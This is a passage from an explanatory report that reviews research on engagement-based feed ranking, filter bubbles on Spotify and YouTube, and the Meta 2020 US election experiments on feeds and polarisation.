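Facebook's researchers had claimed that the ranking rewarded outrage and that publishers and parties were adapting to it. Andy Stone, a company spokesman, addressed a broader claim in his reply to Hagey and Horwitz: "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No." He correctly noted that partisan divisions in the United States had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Backstrom responded more directly, saying that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation and that Facebook employed a team to find and limit the damage. The proposals Zuckerberg resisted included that team's.

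The leaked papers still need careful reading. Gizmodo, which published many of them, calls them an unfiltered but fragmented record. An employee's memo can be wrong, and people whose job is to find harm will write more about harm than about what works. Few of the papers were written after mid-2020, so they can't show how Facebook ranks posts now. Narayanan describes even his formula as his best understanding. The quotations are more convincing when they record a decision or a test result than when they give someone's opinion of the company.

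Matt Motyl, a former senior researcher at Meta, gave the BBC dozens of internal research documents for an investigation published in March 2026 and reprinted by MyJoyOnline. According to one, an engagement-based algorithm "tends to reward negativity", and the financial incentives it creates do not appear to match the company's mission. Another describes how people respond unusually strongly to posts that offend their moral beliefs, and how the software treats this as a sign that they want more. Motyl's documents support Haugen's, but they may describe the same period, since his work on ranking experiments ended in 2023.

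An anonymous former Meta engineer also told the BBC that a senior vice-president decided to stop limiting "borderline" posts, which are harmful but legal, while the company was losing ground to TikTok. This allegation is more serious because it describes a deliberate choice rather than an unforeseen effect, but it rests on one person's account. Meta replied, "Any suggestion that we deliberately amplify harmful content for financial gain is wrong."

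### How ranking changes what people post

The Polish party's move from 50% to 80% negative posts suggests that ranking can change what people post, an effect that studies of individual users can miss. *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (Clementson, 2026), a commentary in a Harvard journal, argues that people learn which messages spread because ranking rewards some over others. Over time this changes the posts available to everyone, including people who never use the ranked feed.

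A randomized experiment on users would detect little of this. Suppose half of all political posts were negative before a new ranking arrived, and parties then raised the share to 80%. Researchers give one group of users the ranked feed, in which 85% of political posts are negative, and another group a chronological feed, in which 80% are. The experiment finds a difference of five percentage points, although the share in the ranked feed is 35 points higher than before the new ranking. It does not detect the other 30 points because they affect both groups equally. Clementson concludes that small effects on users' beliefs in short experiments are compatible with a serious long-term effect on public information. The argument is sound, but measuring the supply effect requires data on the people who post.

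Much of that data concerns the US Congress. *Measuring Partisanship and Representation in Online Congressional Communications* (Kistner, Heseltine and colleagues, 2025) covers about 4.7 million tweets, 2.4 million Facebook posts and 184,000 email newsletters that 1,034 members wrote between 2009 and 2022. It uses language models to classify each message by purpose, such as claiming credit for a law, helping constituents or attacking the other party. Attacks and other partisan messages drew far more engagement than messages about constituency service or legislative achievements. Members also became more partisan and more negative over the period. In November, Petrova (2026) reported in *Social media rewards politicians for negative partisan attacks, study finds* that the *American Political Science Review* had published the study.

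The reward and the trend fit Clementson's argument, but the newsletters also became more partisan and negative, even though no engagement ranking decides who receives an email. Politicians may have carried habits from social media into their newsletters, or they may have become more hostile everywhere for other reasons, such as growing polarisation. Likes and shares also depend on the audience's taste as well as the ranking, and these data alone can't separate the two.

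Cable television and social media offer similar incentives to politicians who want attention. Jacob, Lelkes and Westwood (2026), in *Entrepreneurs of conflict*, examined 2.2 million statements from the 2023–2025 Congress. They counted personal attacks, such as insults or accusations of dishonesty, but not criticism of policies. Members who often attacked others personally received much more media coverage. They did not raise more money, win by larger margins or pass more laws, and they were no more common in districts where voters disliked the other party intensely. Posts containing insults were shared 606 times on average, compared with 244 for posts about policy.

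### When hostility does not pay

Engagement rises with hostility only up to a point. *The Politics Attention Makes* (2026) compares posts by an automated toxicity score from 0 to 1. On X, the expected reward in likes and other responses rises until a score of about 0.14, which is mildly antagonistic, and then falls. On Bluesky, a smaller rival, it peaks at about 0.31. The most successful 1% of posts on X are less toxic than the typical post, with a median score of 0.039 compared with 0.065.

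This helps to explain why a study of US state and federal politicians' posts seems to conflict with the work on Congress. PsyPost's *Sharing false information online boosts visibility for Republican legislators, study finds* reports that uncivil posts generally reduced legislators' visibility. But *Political Elites in the Attention Economy* (2024), which measures civility in legislators' posts, counts a post as uncivil if its toxicity score exceeds 0.82, and only 0.8% of tweets do. An ordinary attack on the other party's budget would score well below that, so politicians can learn to attack more often without becoming abusive.

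They can also ignore the incentive. *Does User Engagement Shape Congressional Candidates' Issue Agendas on Twitter?* (Ramaswamy and Bailey, 2026) analysed more than 3.4 million tweets by congressional candidates in the 2020 and 2022 elections. Tweets about guns, abortion, race or Donald Trump's impeachment drew much more engagement than tweets about the economy or health care. Yet candidates mostly discussed the subjects voters cared about, and those who gained the most engagement from divisive subjects were no more likely to raise them. This is partly because the extra engagement shrinks as a candidate returns to the same divisive issue. The study covers what candidates talk about, whereas the Polish party described a change of tone. The two findings could both be right, because a candidate can keep talking about health care but blame the other party for it more often.

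Sometimes the feedback seems to encourage better conversation. *From Attention to Dialogue* (2026), a study of US legislators who address members of the other party, finds that incivility in replies raised Republicans' engagement by 18%, but uncivil mentions reduced engagement for both parties. Legislators who received more engagement went on to use more language about causes and specific topics, but this association may only mean that legislators who explain themselves well attract larger audiences.

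Ordinary users respond to feedback too. Ceylan and Wood (2026), in *From likes to trusts*, argue that people quickly learn which posts get likes, and then share interesting material even when it is inaccurate. But almost all the users in their studies said that spreading accurate information mattered.

A study of 37 German news outlets found no rise in clickbait when Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016, even though news organisations might be expected to adapt fastest because they employ people to track their audience figures. Twitter may have brought these outlets too few readers to justify rewriting headlines. The effect of a ranking also depends on what it rewards. Clickbait is written to win clicks, while Facebook's 2018 ranking gave points mainly for comments and reshares, and Peretti complained about posts that started arguments.

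## Spotify, YouTube and the evidence for filter bubbles

In *The Filter Bubble* (2011), the internet activist Eli Pariser argued that personalised ranking was isolating people without their knowledge. He had asked friends to search Google for "Egypt" during that year's revolution. The revolution featured prominently on one friend's first page of results but was missing from another's. Pariser warned that such filtering would hide opposing views and damage public debate. In June 2011 the journalist Jacob Weisberg tried a similar test on five people with different political views, and their results hardly differed. Both tests were too small to be conclusive.

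Pariser's claim requires personalised ranking to narrow what each person sees, not just show people different things. The narrowing also has to change what people know or think, or it would do little harm to public debate. Researchers have mostly tested these two effects separately.

### Spotify's podcast experiment

The cleanest test of whether recommendations narrow what people consume is about podcasts. Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, report an experiment on 852,937 paying Spotify users in 17 countries who had never streamed a podcast on the service. For two weeks in April and May 2019, they all saw a row of ten suggested podcasts near the top of the app's home screen. For a randomly chosen group, a model picked the ten using each person's music listening and demographic details. Everyone else saw the ten podcasts most popular with users of their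 gender, age group and country. The objective of both sets of suggestions was to get people to listen to more podcasts.

Personalisation raised the number of podcast streams per user by 28.9%. The whole increase came from people who would not otherwise have tried a podcast. To measure variety, the researchers used Shannon entropy:

H = −(s₁ ln s₁ + s₂ ln s₂ + … + sₙ ln sₙ)

Here s₁ is the share of a person's streams in the first podcast category, s₂ the share in the second, and so on through Spotify's 13 categories. Someone who listens only to comedy scores 0. Someone who splits their streams equally between comedy and news scores 0.69, and a 90/10 split scores 0.33.

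Among people who streamed at least one podcast, average entropy was 11.5% lower in the personalised group. That comparison is slightly unfair because personalisation brought in new listeners, who may already have had narrower tastes. But Holtz and colleagues still estimated a fall of 11.3% among people who would have listened under either system. Listeners also became less like one another, as a measure of how far each person's mix of categories was from the average mix rose by 6.0%.

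This is the pattern Pariser described, in which each person hears a narrower range and people have less in common. But if non-listeners are counted as having no variety, personalisation increased average variety by 21%, because more people listened to something. The effects shrank quickly once the experiment ended. The suggestions stayed the same for the full two weeks, so the experiment could not show whether a system that keeps learning from its users would narrow their listening further.

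Other recommenders have had the opposite effect. Holtz and colleagues cite a 2019 field experiment by Lee and Hosanagar in which recommendations left each person's variety the same or slightly higher but reduced variety across the whole audience. Suppose four people each consume a different item, A, B, C or D. If a recommender persuades all four to consume A and B, each person's range doubles, but C and D lose their audience. Whether recommendations narrow what people consume therefore depends on the system.

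### How much engagement variety costs

Spotify compared only two systems, but a company deciding how much variety to offer would want to know the whole frontier, meaning the most engagement it could keep at each level of variety. *Optimal Engagement-Diversity Tradeoffs in Social Media* (Baumann, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) calculates this frontier for a simplified version of Twitter. In the model, each user has a fixed probability of retweeting each type of post, and the platform chooses which types to add to each user's feed. Engagement is the number of retweets.

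They measure diversity, written δ, by the type of post that a user sees least, taking the worst case among all users. If δ is 0.03, then for every 100 posts the platform adds to a user's feed, that user sees at least three of every type, including any that arrive through retweets. The share of engagement lost by guaranteeing this is limited:

Cost ≤ Tδ(1 − α/β)

T is the number of types, β is the highest probability that any user will retweet any type, and α is a lower bound on each user's average retweet probability. With four types and δ = 0.05, the platform loses at most 4 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 10% of its engagement if α is half of β, and at most 2% if α is 90% of β. Variety reduces engagement less when people are willing to share many kinds of post than when each person cares about only one.

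Baumann and colleagues then estimated the frontier from tweets by 7,284 users discussing abortion and 3,975 users discussing gun control in the summer of 2016. They sorted the tweets into types by grouping related hashtags.

| Engagement given up | Diversity, abortion tweets | Diversity, gun-control tweets |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 0.03 | about 0.025 |
| 10% | about 0.07 | about 0.04 |
| Equal amounts of every type | 0.25 | 0.20 |

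For the abortion tweets, giving up 10% of engagement would take the platform a little over a quarter of the way to showing equal amounts of everything. In the theoretical worst case, the same diversity would require giving up 21%. A company might not accept even the smaller loss, since Facebook's chief executive was unwilling to launch a fix that materially reduced the company's main engagement measure.

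These figures come from a calculation, not an experiment on users. The model keeps people's tastes fixed, so it can't show them developing new interests or leaving out of boredom. Holtz and colleagues cite an earlier study of Spotify in which people with more varied listening were less likely to leave. If variety itself keeps people on a service, a calculation based on immediate engagement will overstate how much variety reduces engagement in the long term.

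### YouTube and the "rabbit hole"

YouTube attracted more serious accusations than Spotify. It had replaced clicks with watch time as its objective in 2012, and critics argued that this rewarded whatever kept people watching, including extreme material. In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote that videos of Donald Trump's rallies led to white supremacist rants, and videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons. She said YouTube might be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century".

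*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a filter bubble, in which recommendations resemble what the user has already watched, from a rabbit hole, in which they also become more extreme over time. The claim that recommenders lead users down rabbit holes is therefore stronger than Pariser's claim about filter bubbles. Someone whose recommendations have been mildly conservative for ten years may be in a filter bubble but has not gone down a rabbit hole.

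In 2019 YouTube changed its system to recommend fewer "borderline" videos, meaning those that came close to breaking its rules. The company said that watch time from recommendations of these videos and harmful misinformation fell by 50%, and later reported a 70% fall for recommendations from channels the viewer did not subscribe to. *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022) reports that nobody had independently checked these figures against data on what people watched. Most of the detailed research covers the period after the change, so it can't show that Tufekci was wrong about 2018.

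The best-known evidence for radicalisation, *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues, 2019), does include earlier years. It used more than 72 million comments on 330,925 videos to compare ordinary media channels with three groups of political channels: the "Intellectual Dark Web", which discusses controversial subjects such as race and IQ; the "alt-lite", which flirts with white supremacist ideas but denies supporting them; and the openly white supremacist "alt-right". People who had commented only on the two milder groups consistently moved on to commenting on alt-right videos, and they made up a significant share of the alt-right's commenters. Almost none of the comments the researchers checked by hand criticised the video, so most of these people were probably not commenting to argue.

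This is good evidence that some users became more extreme, but it doesn't show that recommendations caused the change. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues recorded more than two million recommendations between May and July 2019 and simulated a viewer who followed them at random for five steps. Starting from an alt-lite channel, the simulated viewer found an alt-right channel about 4% of the time by following YouTube's suggestions of related channels, and about 0.05% of the time by following suggested videos. The second figure is probably too high, because more than three-quarters of the suggested videos came from channels outside the study, and the simulation ignored them. But the researchers collected recommendations without personalisation, so a real alt-lite fan might have seen more extreme ones.

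### What people watched and what YouTube suggested

In a 2021 study, Hosseinmardi and colleagues examined the web browsing of a large, representative group of Americans from 2016 to 2019. On average, people did not watch more radical videos over time or as a long session went on, and those who watched such videos tended to visit similar sites elsewhere. Chen and colleagues report that 36% to 41% of views of these videos in that study came from links outside YouTube. But the records did not include the recommendations people saw, so YouTube could have been suggesting radical videos that most people ignored.

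Chen and colleagues filled this gap with a browser extension that recorded the videos people watched and the ones YouTube suggested beside them. It ran on the computers of 1,181 US adults between July and December 2020. The researchers used expert lists to identify "extremist" channels and milder "alternative" ones, a broad category that included Joe Rogan's. About 15% of participants watched at least one alternative video and 6% at least one extremist video, but 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels. Viewers tended to have expressed hostility towards women or Black people in a survey two years earlier.

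The researchers then counted rabbit-hole events, adding one condition at a time:

| Condition | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 7.3% |
| The video was from a more extreme type of channel than the previous one | 5.4% |
| The viewer did not subscribe to that channel | 4.7% |
| The viewer did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 3.0% |

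Events that met all four conditions made up 0.01% of video visits. This is strong evidence that YouTube was not radicalising large numbers of users in late 2020. It is weaker evidence that recommendations were harmless, because 3% of a very large audience is a lot of people. The last two conditions also rest on the assumption that users subscribe by free choice, although an earlier recommendation may have led them to subscribe. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that people susceptible to such videos may have been radicalised before 2019.

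Their data contain clearer signs of a filter bubble, because YouTube mostly recommended alternative videos to people who were already watching one. When participants watched an alternative video, 48% of the recommendations beside it were for other alternative videos. Such recommendations were very rare beside mainstream news and other kinds of video.

### Bots with and without preferences

Researchers often audit YouTube with bots, automated accounts that watch videos according to a fixed rule. *The Impact of YouTube Recommendation Algorithms on Filter Bubble and Media Bias* used three such accounts in March 2025, one focused on politics, one on the environment and one on random subjects. YouTube quickly adapted to the interests of the first two and offered them a less varied selection. Because it used only one account for each kind of interest, the audit can't separate the effect of the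 interest from chance. Liu and colleagues describe a much larger audit by Haroon and colleagues, which used 100,000 bots. It found that YouTube directed right-wing accounts towards extreme videos, but that recommendations became only slightly more extreme as an account followed more of them.

Even a large audit can mislead, because a bot that follows a rule has no preferences. Suppose a committed partisan would choose partisan videos 60% of the time. YouTube learns this and makes 30% of their recommendations partisan, compared with 2% for most people. A bot that copies the partisan's history and then clicks on recommendations at random will watch partisan videos 30% of the time. The audit will correctly show that YouTube recommended far more partisan videos to this account than usual, but a partisan who also clicked at random would watch half as many as they would have chosen themselves.

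Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, used bots to measure this difference. They started with the viewing histories of 125 real people, mostly heavy viewers of far-right channels. For each history, four bots watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them. One bot then watched the next 60 videos from the person's history, while the other three followed recommendations. Of these three, one chose the top video in the sidebar, another chose a random sidebar video and the third chose a random video from the homepage.

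The bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the bot that copied the real person. The difference was small for people with centrist histories and large for the heaviest far-right viewers. The experiment also helped explain why people in the 2021 study who watched several far-right videos in a row tended to watch more of them later. Bots that followed recommendations after such a run drifted back towards moderate videos, so the later viewing probably reflected a change in the viewers' interests.

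In another test, bots with a far-right history switched to a centrist's viewing habits. Far-right videos almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90. Someone who loses interest in extreme politics would therefore still be recommended some of these videos for a while.

The experiment shows that YouTube's recommendations in early 2023 were milder than what heavy partisans watched. It does not quite show what they would have watched without recommendations, because real viewers click on recommendations too, and years of doing so may have helped form their tastes. The viewing histories also came only from desktop computers, and the bots compressed several months of viewing into two or three days.

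### Whether slanted recommendations change opinions

Liu and colleagues tested whether recommendations changed people's minds, which none of these studies had measured. They built a video site that looked like YouTube, filled it with real YouTube videos and controlled the recommendations. Their four experiments, run between 2021 and 2024, had 8,883 participants.

In the first three, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then repeatedly chose the next one from four suggestions, watching up to five videos in total. A random half were offered two videos from each side. For the others, three of the four suggestions took the same side as the video they had just watched. Participants answered questions about the issue a week before and immediately after.

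The slanted suggestions changed what people watched. Liberals chose liberal videos six percentage points more often than with balanced suggestions, and conservatives chose them 12 points less often. But their opinions barely changed. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), the only significant changes were shifts of 0.03 and 0.05 towards the conservative side, both in the third experiment. The experiments could reliably detect average changes of 0.02 to 0.04, so a large immediate effect is unlikely.

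The fourth experiment tested the rabbit hole theory by showing people a fixed series of videos about the minimum wage that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme. The increase made no detectable difference. Moderates did move slightly towards the side whose videos they watched, so the videos could persuade people.

Viewing sessions averaged 23 minutes, too short to show what years of recommendations might do. An average effect can also hide a strong effect on a few people. If slanted suggestions moved 1% of participants halfway along the scale and left everyone else unchanged, the average would move by 0.005, far too little to detect. Those few people could still matter a great deal if they became violent. The site also didn't use participants' earlier viewing to make suggestions. Experiments on Facebook and X have lasted for weeks or months and used people's own feeds, so they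 are a better test of longer exposure.

### How active readers reshape a popularity ranking

The YouTube research mostly treats users separately, but one person's recommendations also depend on what other people do. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026) studied this effect with 1,534 Americans and a simple news site. Each participant saw a list of ten articles about the same event, two from each of five political positions ranging from extreme left to extreme right. They clicked one article and then said whether they would like or share it on social media. Their responses changed the order that later participants saw.

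The researchers compared two rankings. In the neutral one, all participants shared a single list and each click earned an article one point. In the other, left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning participants each had a separate list, and a click followed by a like or share earned 101 points. Under the second ranking, left- and right-leaning participants clicked on extreme articles from their own side about 20% more, mostly in place of centrist articles. Centrist participants' choices did not change significantly.

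Everyone clicked exactly once per list, but people with extreme views had more influence because they reacted more. In a separate test with 432 people, about half of those with extreme views liked or shared the article they had read, compared with 30% to 40% of the rest. An article gets 101 points from a reader who reacts and 1 point from a reader who doesn't. If 50 out of 100 extreme readers and 35 out of 100 moderate ones react, the extreme group gives out 50 × 101 + 50 = 5,100 points and the moderate group 35 × 101 + 65 = 3,600. The extreme readers' favourites therefore rise up the list. Each step up makes an article about 9% more likely to get a click, so moderate readers on the same side start choosing these articles too.

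The experiment did not test separate lists and the reward for reactions individually, so the 20% increase is their joint effect. In the researchers' simulations, each had an effect alone, and separate lists did more to push the left and right apart. The reward was also extreme, since even Facebook's 2018 ranking gave a comment only 30 times the weight of a like. Participants saw a political label beside each headline and only had to say that they would share an article, without actually sharing it. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how the mechanism works than of how large its effect is on a real platform.

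### Algorithm or choice

Ranking narrowed what people chose in the Spotify and news experiments, while recommendations made partisan viewing milder in the YouTube bot study. The results are compatible because the studies used different baselines. Spotify and the news site compared a personalised list with one that many people shared. Hosseinmardi and colleagues compared recommendations with what people who already had strong preferences watched. In the earlier example, a partisan whose recommendations are 30% partisan sees less partisan material than they would choose, but far more than a shared list would show them.

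The evidence that the algorithm caused narrowing is strongest for Spotify, where random assignment leaves little doubt that personalisation reduced the range of users' listening, though only in podcast categories and only while the personalisation lasted. The ranking on the news site was also the cause, but it worked by magnifying the preferences of the most active readers. For extreme videos on YouTube since 2019, the evidence suggests that users mainly chose what they watched, although recommendations made it easier for an existing audience to find more. The commenters who moved towards the alt-right before then could have been following either their own interests or YouTube's suggestions, and YouTube's old system is no longer available to test.

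## Switching off the Facebook and Instagram algorithms in the 2020 US election

In autumn 2020, during the US presidential election, academics working with Meta changed the feeds of tens of thousands of Facebook and Instagram users for three months. Two professors, Talia Stroud from UT Austin and Joshua Tucker from NYU, led the academic team, and the first four papers came out in July 2023. The main result, as summarised in UT Austin News' *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* (2023), was that the algorithm had a large effect on what people saw, but changing it did not change their political attitudes.

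Meta recruited participants with invitations at the top of their feeds. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that 14.6 million Facebook users saw the invitation and 193,880 of them, or 1.3%, agreed to take part. The researchers drew the samples for several experiments from this pool. The changes to the feeds ran from 24 September to 23 December, and participants answered surveys before and after the 3 November election.

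### Three changes to the feed

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, studied about 23,000 Facebook users and a separate group on Instagram, and gave a randomly chosen part of each sample a chronological feed. The participants were already heavy users. Those who kept the ranked feed spent 73% more time on Facebook each day than the average US monthly user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more, so switching feeds cut time on Facebook by about a fifth. Some of that time went to TikTok, where use rose by 36%, and YouTube, where it rose by 20%.

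On Facebook, the chronological feed contained 15% more political content and 69% more content from untrustworthy sources, though these sources supplied only about 3% of what people saw in the ranked feed. Uncivil content fell by almost half. The chronological feed did not significantly change affective or issue polarisation, knowledge of the election or news, or turnout.

A second experiment removed every reshared post from participants' Facebook feeds, an obvious remedy to try after Facebook's own analysis of reshares. Participants saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and spent about 5% less time on Facebook. Their polarisation did not change significantly, but they became slightly worse at recognising recent news events, because reshares had brought them real news as well as false. The researchers were unsure whether this loss would extend to Facebook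 users in general.

The third experiment, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), targeted echo chambers directly. The researchers studied 23,377 users and pushed down all posts from friends, groups and Pages (public profiles for organisations or public figures) that shared the participant's political leaning, even posts unrelated to politics. A Facebook model estimated each user's leaning, and the researchers classified groups and Pages by their audiences' leanings. On a typical day, the average participant went from seeing 143 posts from like-minded sources to seeing 92.

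| | Ranked feed | Chronological feed | No reshares | Fewer like-minded sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content from like-minded sources | 53.7% | 48.1% | 51.1% | 36.2% |
| Content from sources on the other side | 20.7% | 18.7% | 19.7% | 27.9% |
| Time on Facebook, compared with the average US monthly user | 73% more | 37% more | 64% more | No significant change from the ranked feed |

Even in the third experiment, more of the replacement posts came from politically mixed sources than from opposing ones. Most people follow few accounts they disagree with, so a feed built from followed accounts contains little opposing material. Participants were also more likely than before to react to the like-minded posts they still saw.

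Nyhan and colleagues measured eight political attitudes, including affective polarisation, extremity and belief in false claims, and found no significant change in any. They could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary), and seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 of zero. If the difference in how warmly people felt towards the two parties had a standard deviation of 30 points, 0.03 would be about one point on a 100-point scale. They also made 272 estimates for subgroups, such as people with strong views or little digital skill, and none was significant after correction for the number of tests.

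### Whether ranking separates left and right

The fourth paper looked at all political news links that circulated widely on Facebook, using aggregated data on 208 million US adults from September 2020 through January 2021. For each link, the researchers compared the people who could have seen it, those who saw it and those who clicked, liked, commented or shared.

Their segregation index measures how far apart the audiences are. If the news sites that conservatives see have audiences that are 70% conservative on average, and the sites that liberals see have audiences that are 35% conservative, the index is 0.35, which is about what the researchers found. The index was higher for the news people saw than for the news they could have seen, and higher still for the news they responded to. The researchers concluded that ranking and users' own behaviour both increased segregation. They also found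 a group of sources with almost exclusively conservative audiences, which carried most of the news that Meta's fact-checkers had rated false.

In *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?*, the political scientist Messing (2023) disputed the claim about ranking. Counting by website treats YouTube as one politically mixed source, even if liberals and conservatives watch entirely different videos there. When the researchers counted individual web pages instead, segregation was higher but about the same before and after ranking.

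González-Bailón and Lazer, who co-wrote the paper, replied that this average combines opposite effects. Ranking increased segregation in news shared by individual users and Pages, but greatly reduced it in news shared in groups. It also increased segregation among people with a strong interest in politics. Both sides are describing the same data, and the fairest summary is that ranking increased segregation for some audiences but not overall.

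The results for the chronological feed are similarly mixed. In the table above, the ranked feed has a larger share of like-minded content than the chronological one, but Messing points out that the ranked feed exposed people to less like-minded *political* content. The first figure also counts non-political posts, such as a friend's holiday photos.

Few US Facebook users saw almost exclusively like-minded content. Nyhan and colleagues found that the median user got 50.4% of their content from like-minded sources and 14.7% from sources on the other political side. But about a fifth of Facebook's 231 million monthly US users, or roughly 46 million people, got more than three-quarters of their content from like-minded sources.

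### Why attitudes hardly moved

Much of the explanation is that most of what people see on Facebook isn't political. Political posts made up 6.9% of what the median user saw, and about 14% of what participants who kept the ranked feed saw. At 14%, cutting 51 like-minded posts a day removes about seven political ones. Participants could still get political information from television, websites and conversation, and by October 2020 most had presumably made up their minds about Donald Trump.

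In another of the project's experiments, researchers paid people to deactivate Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the election. Affective polarisation fell by about 0.03 standard deviations in both groups, which was not significant after correction for multiple tests. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports that removing political ads for six weeks had no detectable effect on polarisation, knowledge or turnout.

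The experiments can't establish that the algorithm matters little for polarisation. The chronological-feed study could reliably detect changes in affective polarisation of about 0.032 standard deviations or more. Affective polarisation in the United States rose by about 1.1 standard deviations between 1978 and 2020, or roughly 0.026 a year. The scales aren't identical, so the comparison is rough, but a cause that added 0.026 every year could account for the whole national increase and still be too weak for a three-month experiment to detect reliably.

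There are better reasons to doubt that social media was the main cause of polarisation. Polarisation had been rising for more than two decades before Facebook existed, and between 1996 and 2012 it rose fastest among the groups least likely to use the internet. Other countries with just as much social media show no consistent increase. This evidence counts against Facebook as the main cause of the rise since the 1970s, but it is less informative about whether Facebook has made polarisation somewhat worse in recent years.

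Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't capture effects that build up over years, but they note that people who had joined Facebook recently responded no differently from long-standing users. If years of exposure had gradually made people's opinions harder to change, newer users should have responded more. This evidence is weak, though, because few American adults were new to Facebook in 2020.

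A longer experiment of the same kind would still miss any effect that works through other people. Participants with a chronological feed saw what their friends posted, much of which those friends had found in their own ranked feeds. Newspapers and politicians kept writing for the ranked feed that nearly everyone else had. This is the supply effect Clementson describes. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) also criticises using the Meta experiments to rule out effects on society as a whole. Testing for such effects would require changing the feed for whole towns or networks of friends, which the 2020 project did not do.

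Switching an algorithm off may also not undo the effects it had while it was on. People may have followed certain accounts because of the ranking and kept following them afterwards. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found that on X in 2023, switching the algorithm on moved opinions, while switching it off had no comparable effect. Earlier exposure is therefore a serious explanation for the Meta results, though X under Elon Musk was a different platform from Facebook in 2020. Nyhan and colleagues also only reduced like-minded content, because increasing it might have harmed participants. An increase could have had a larger effect.

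The experiments do show that changing an individual adult's feed in the middle of an election campaign will not noticeably change that person's politics within a few months. This is evidence against a chronological feed as a quick cure for polarisation.

### The emergency measures

Around the 2020 election, Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures to limit inflammatory posts and false claims of voter fraud. These changed the ranked feed partway through the chronological-feed study, which made it a poor baseline, and the paper did not report them. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the study therefore compared the chronological feed with a ranked feed that showed less of this content than usual.

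Bagchi and colleagues used a separate set of Meta data to track views of more than a thousand news outlets. Between the election and early March 2021, untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by around 24%. In the experiment, the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues think the emergency measures may explain a considerable part of this difference.

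A rough calculation suggests that the measures account for nearly half of the gap between the two feeds. For every 100 untrustworthy posts in the chronological feed, the ranked feed showed 59. If the measures reduced the ranked figure by 24% throughout the study and did not affect the chronological feed, the ranked feed would have shown about 78 without them, still 22% fewer than the chronological feed. The true figure is uncertain, because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently, and Bagchi and colleagues say that a surge in election misinformation may have affected their estimate.

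The timing of Meta's emergency measures complicates the matter further. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes 12 of the 63 measures from a leaked congressional memo that Jackson helped write. Some reduced a post's distribution in proportion to the software's estimate of the probability that it broke the rules, so a post judged 60% likely to be hate speech would lose 60% of its distribution. On 30 November, Meta stopped demoting posts with keywords about voter fraud. It withdrew the proportional reductions in early December, while the experiment was still running, and brought both measures back after the attack on the Capitol on 6 January.

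Other measures may have started before the election. *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (González-Bailón et al., 2024), a later paper from the same project, found that views of large misinformation cascades fell almost to zero in the two weeks before election day. The ranked feed therefore changed several times over the three months, and the dates of most changes are still not public.

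Guess and colleagues replied that they had compared the chronological feed with the ranking Facebook used at the time, and that they had warned in the paper that a different ranking might give different results. Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* reports that they stood by their conclusions. Meta said that it had been open about the measures, and newspapers had reported on its plans in October 2020. Michael Wagner, a political communication researcher who observed the project as its independent rapporteur, agreed that Facebook had announced the changes but said the researchers had not discussed them much. *Science*, which had published the study, ran an editorial alongside the criticism. Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing* describes the editorial as casting doubt on Meta's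 use of the paper to defend itself.

The authors' reply is correct, but in it they give up the broader claim that Facebook's ordinary ranking protects people from false news. It is harder to say how the measures affected the results on attitudes. With normal ranking, the two feeds would probably have differed less in untrustworthy content, but they might have differed more in other ways.

### Research with the company's permission

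The project had real safeguards. The academics took no money from Meta, had the final say over the analysis and the text, and registered their plans before they had the data. Meta could not block publication. Wagner called the studies "rigorous, carefully checked, transparent, ethical, and path-breaking".

Wagner also concluded that Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence. Meta funded the work, and 12 of its employees were co-authors of the chronological-feed paper. According to University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Does social media polarize voters?*, Wagner said that Meta's researchers expected the feed experiments to show no large effects and pushed to finish those papers first. That order would make the first headlines reassuring whatever came later, without Meta having to alter any results.

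Advance registration stops researchers from choosing a flattering analysis after seeing the data, but Bagchi and colleagues point out that platforms don't have to register changes to their algorithms. A company that knows what a study will measure could improve its feed while the study runs. The election itself gave Meta an obvious reason to change its feed in 2020, and there is no sign that it did so to influence the study, but outsiders would have had great difficulty finding out if it had.

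They would have even more difficulty now. Bagchi and colleagues relied on a dataset that Facebook has not updated since 2022, and Jackson reports that the 2020 partnership, which Wagner called "independence by permission", had no equivalent for the 2024 election. Other researchers can apply to use the 2020 data through an archive at the University of Michigan, but only for the purposes for which the project created them.

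### The chronological feed as a remedy

Critics of engagement ranking often propose a chronological feed instead, and some laws now require large platforms to offer a feed without personalised ranking. A chronological feed is easy to understand and gives the company no weights to adjust. The 2020 experiment provides the best evidence of what people would get from one.

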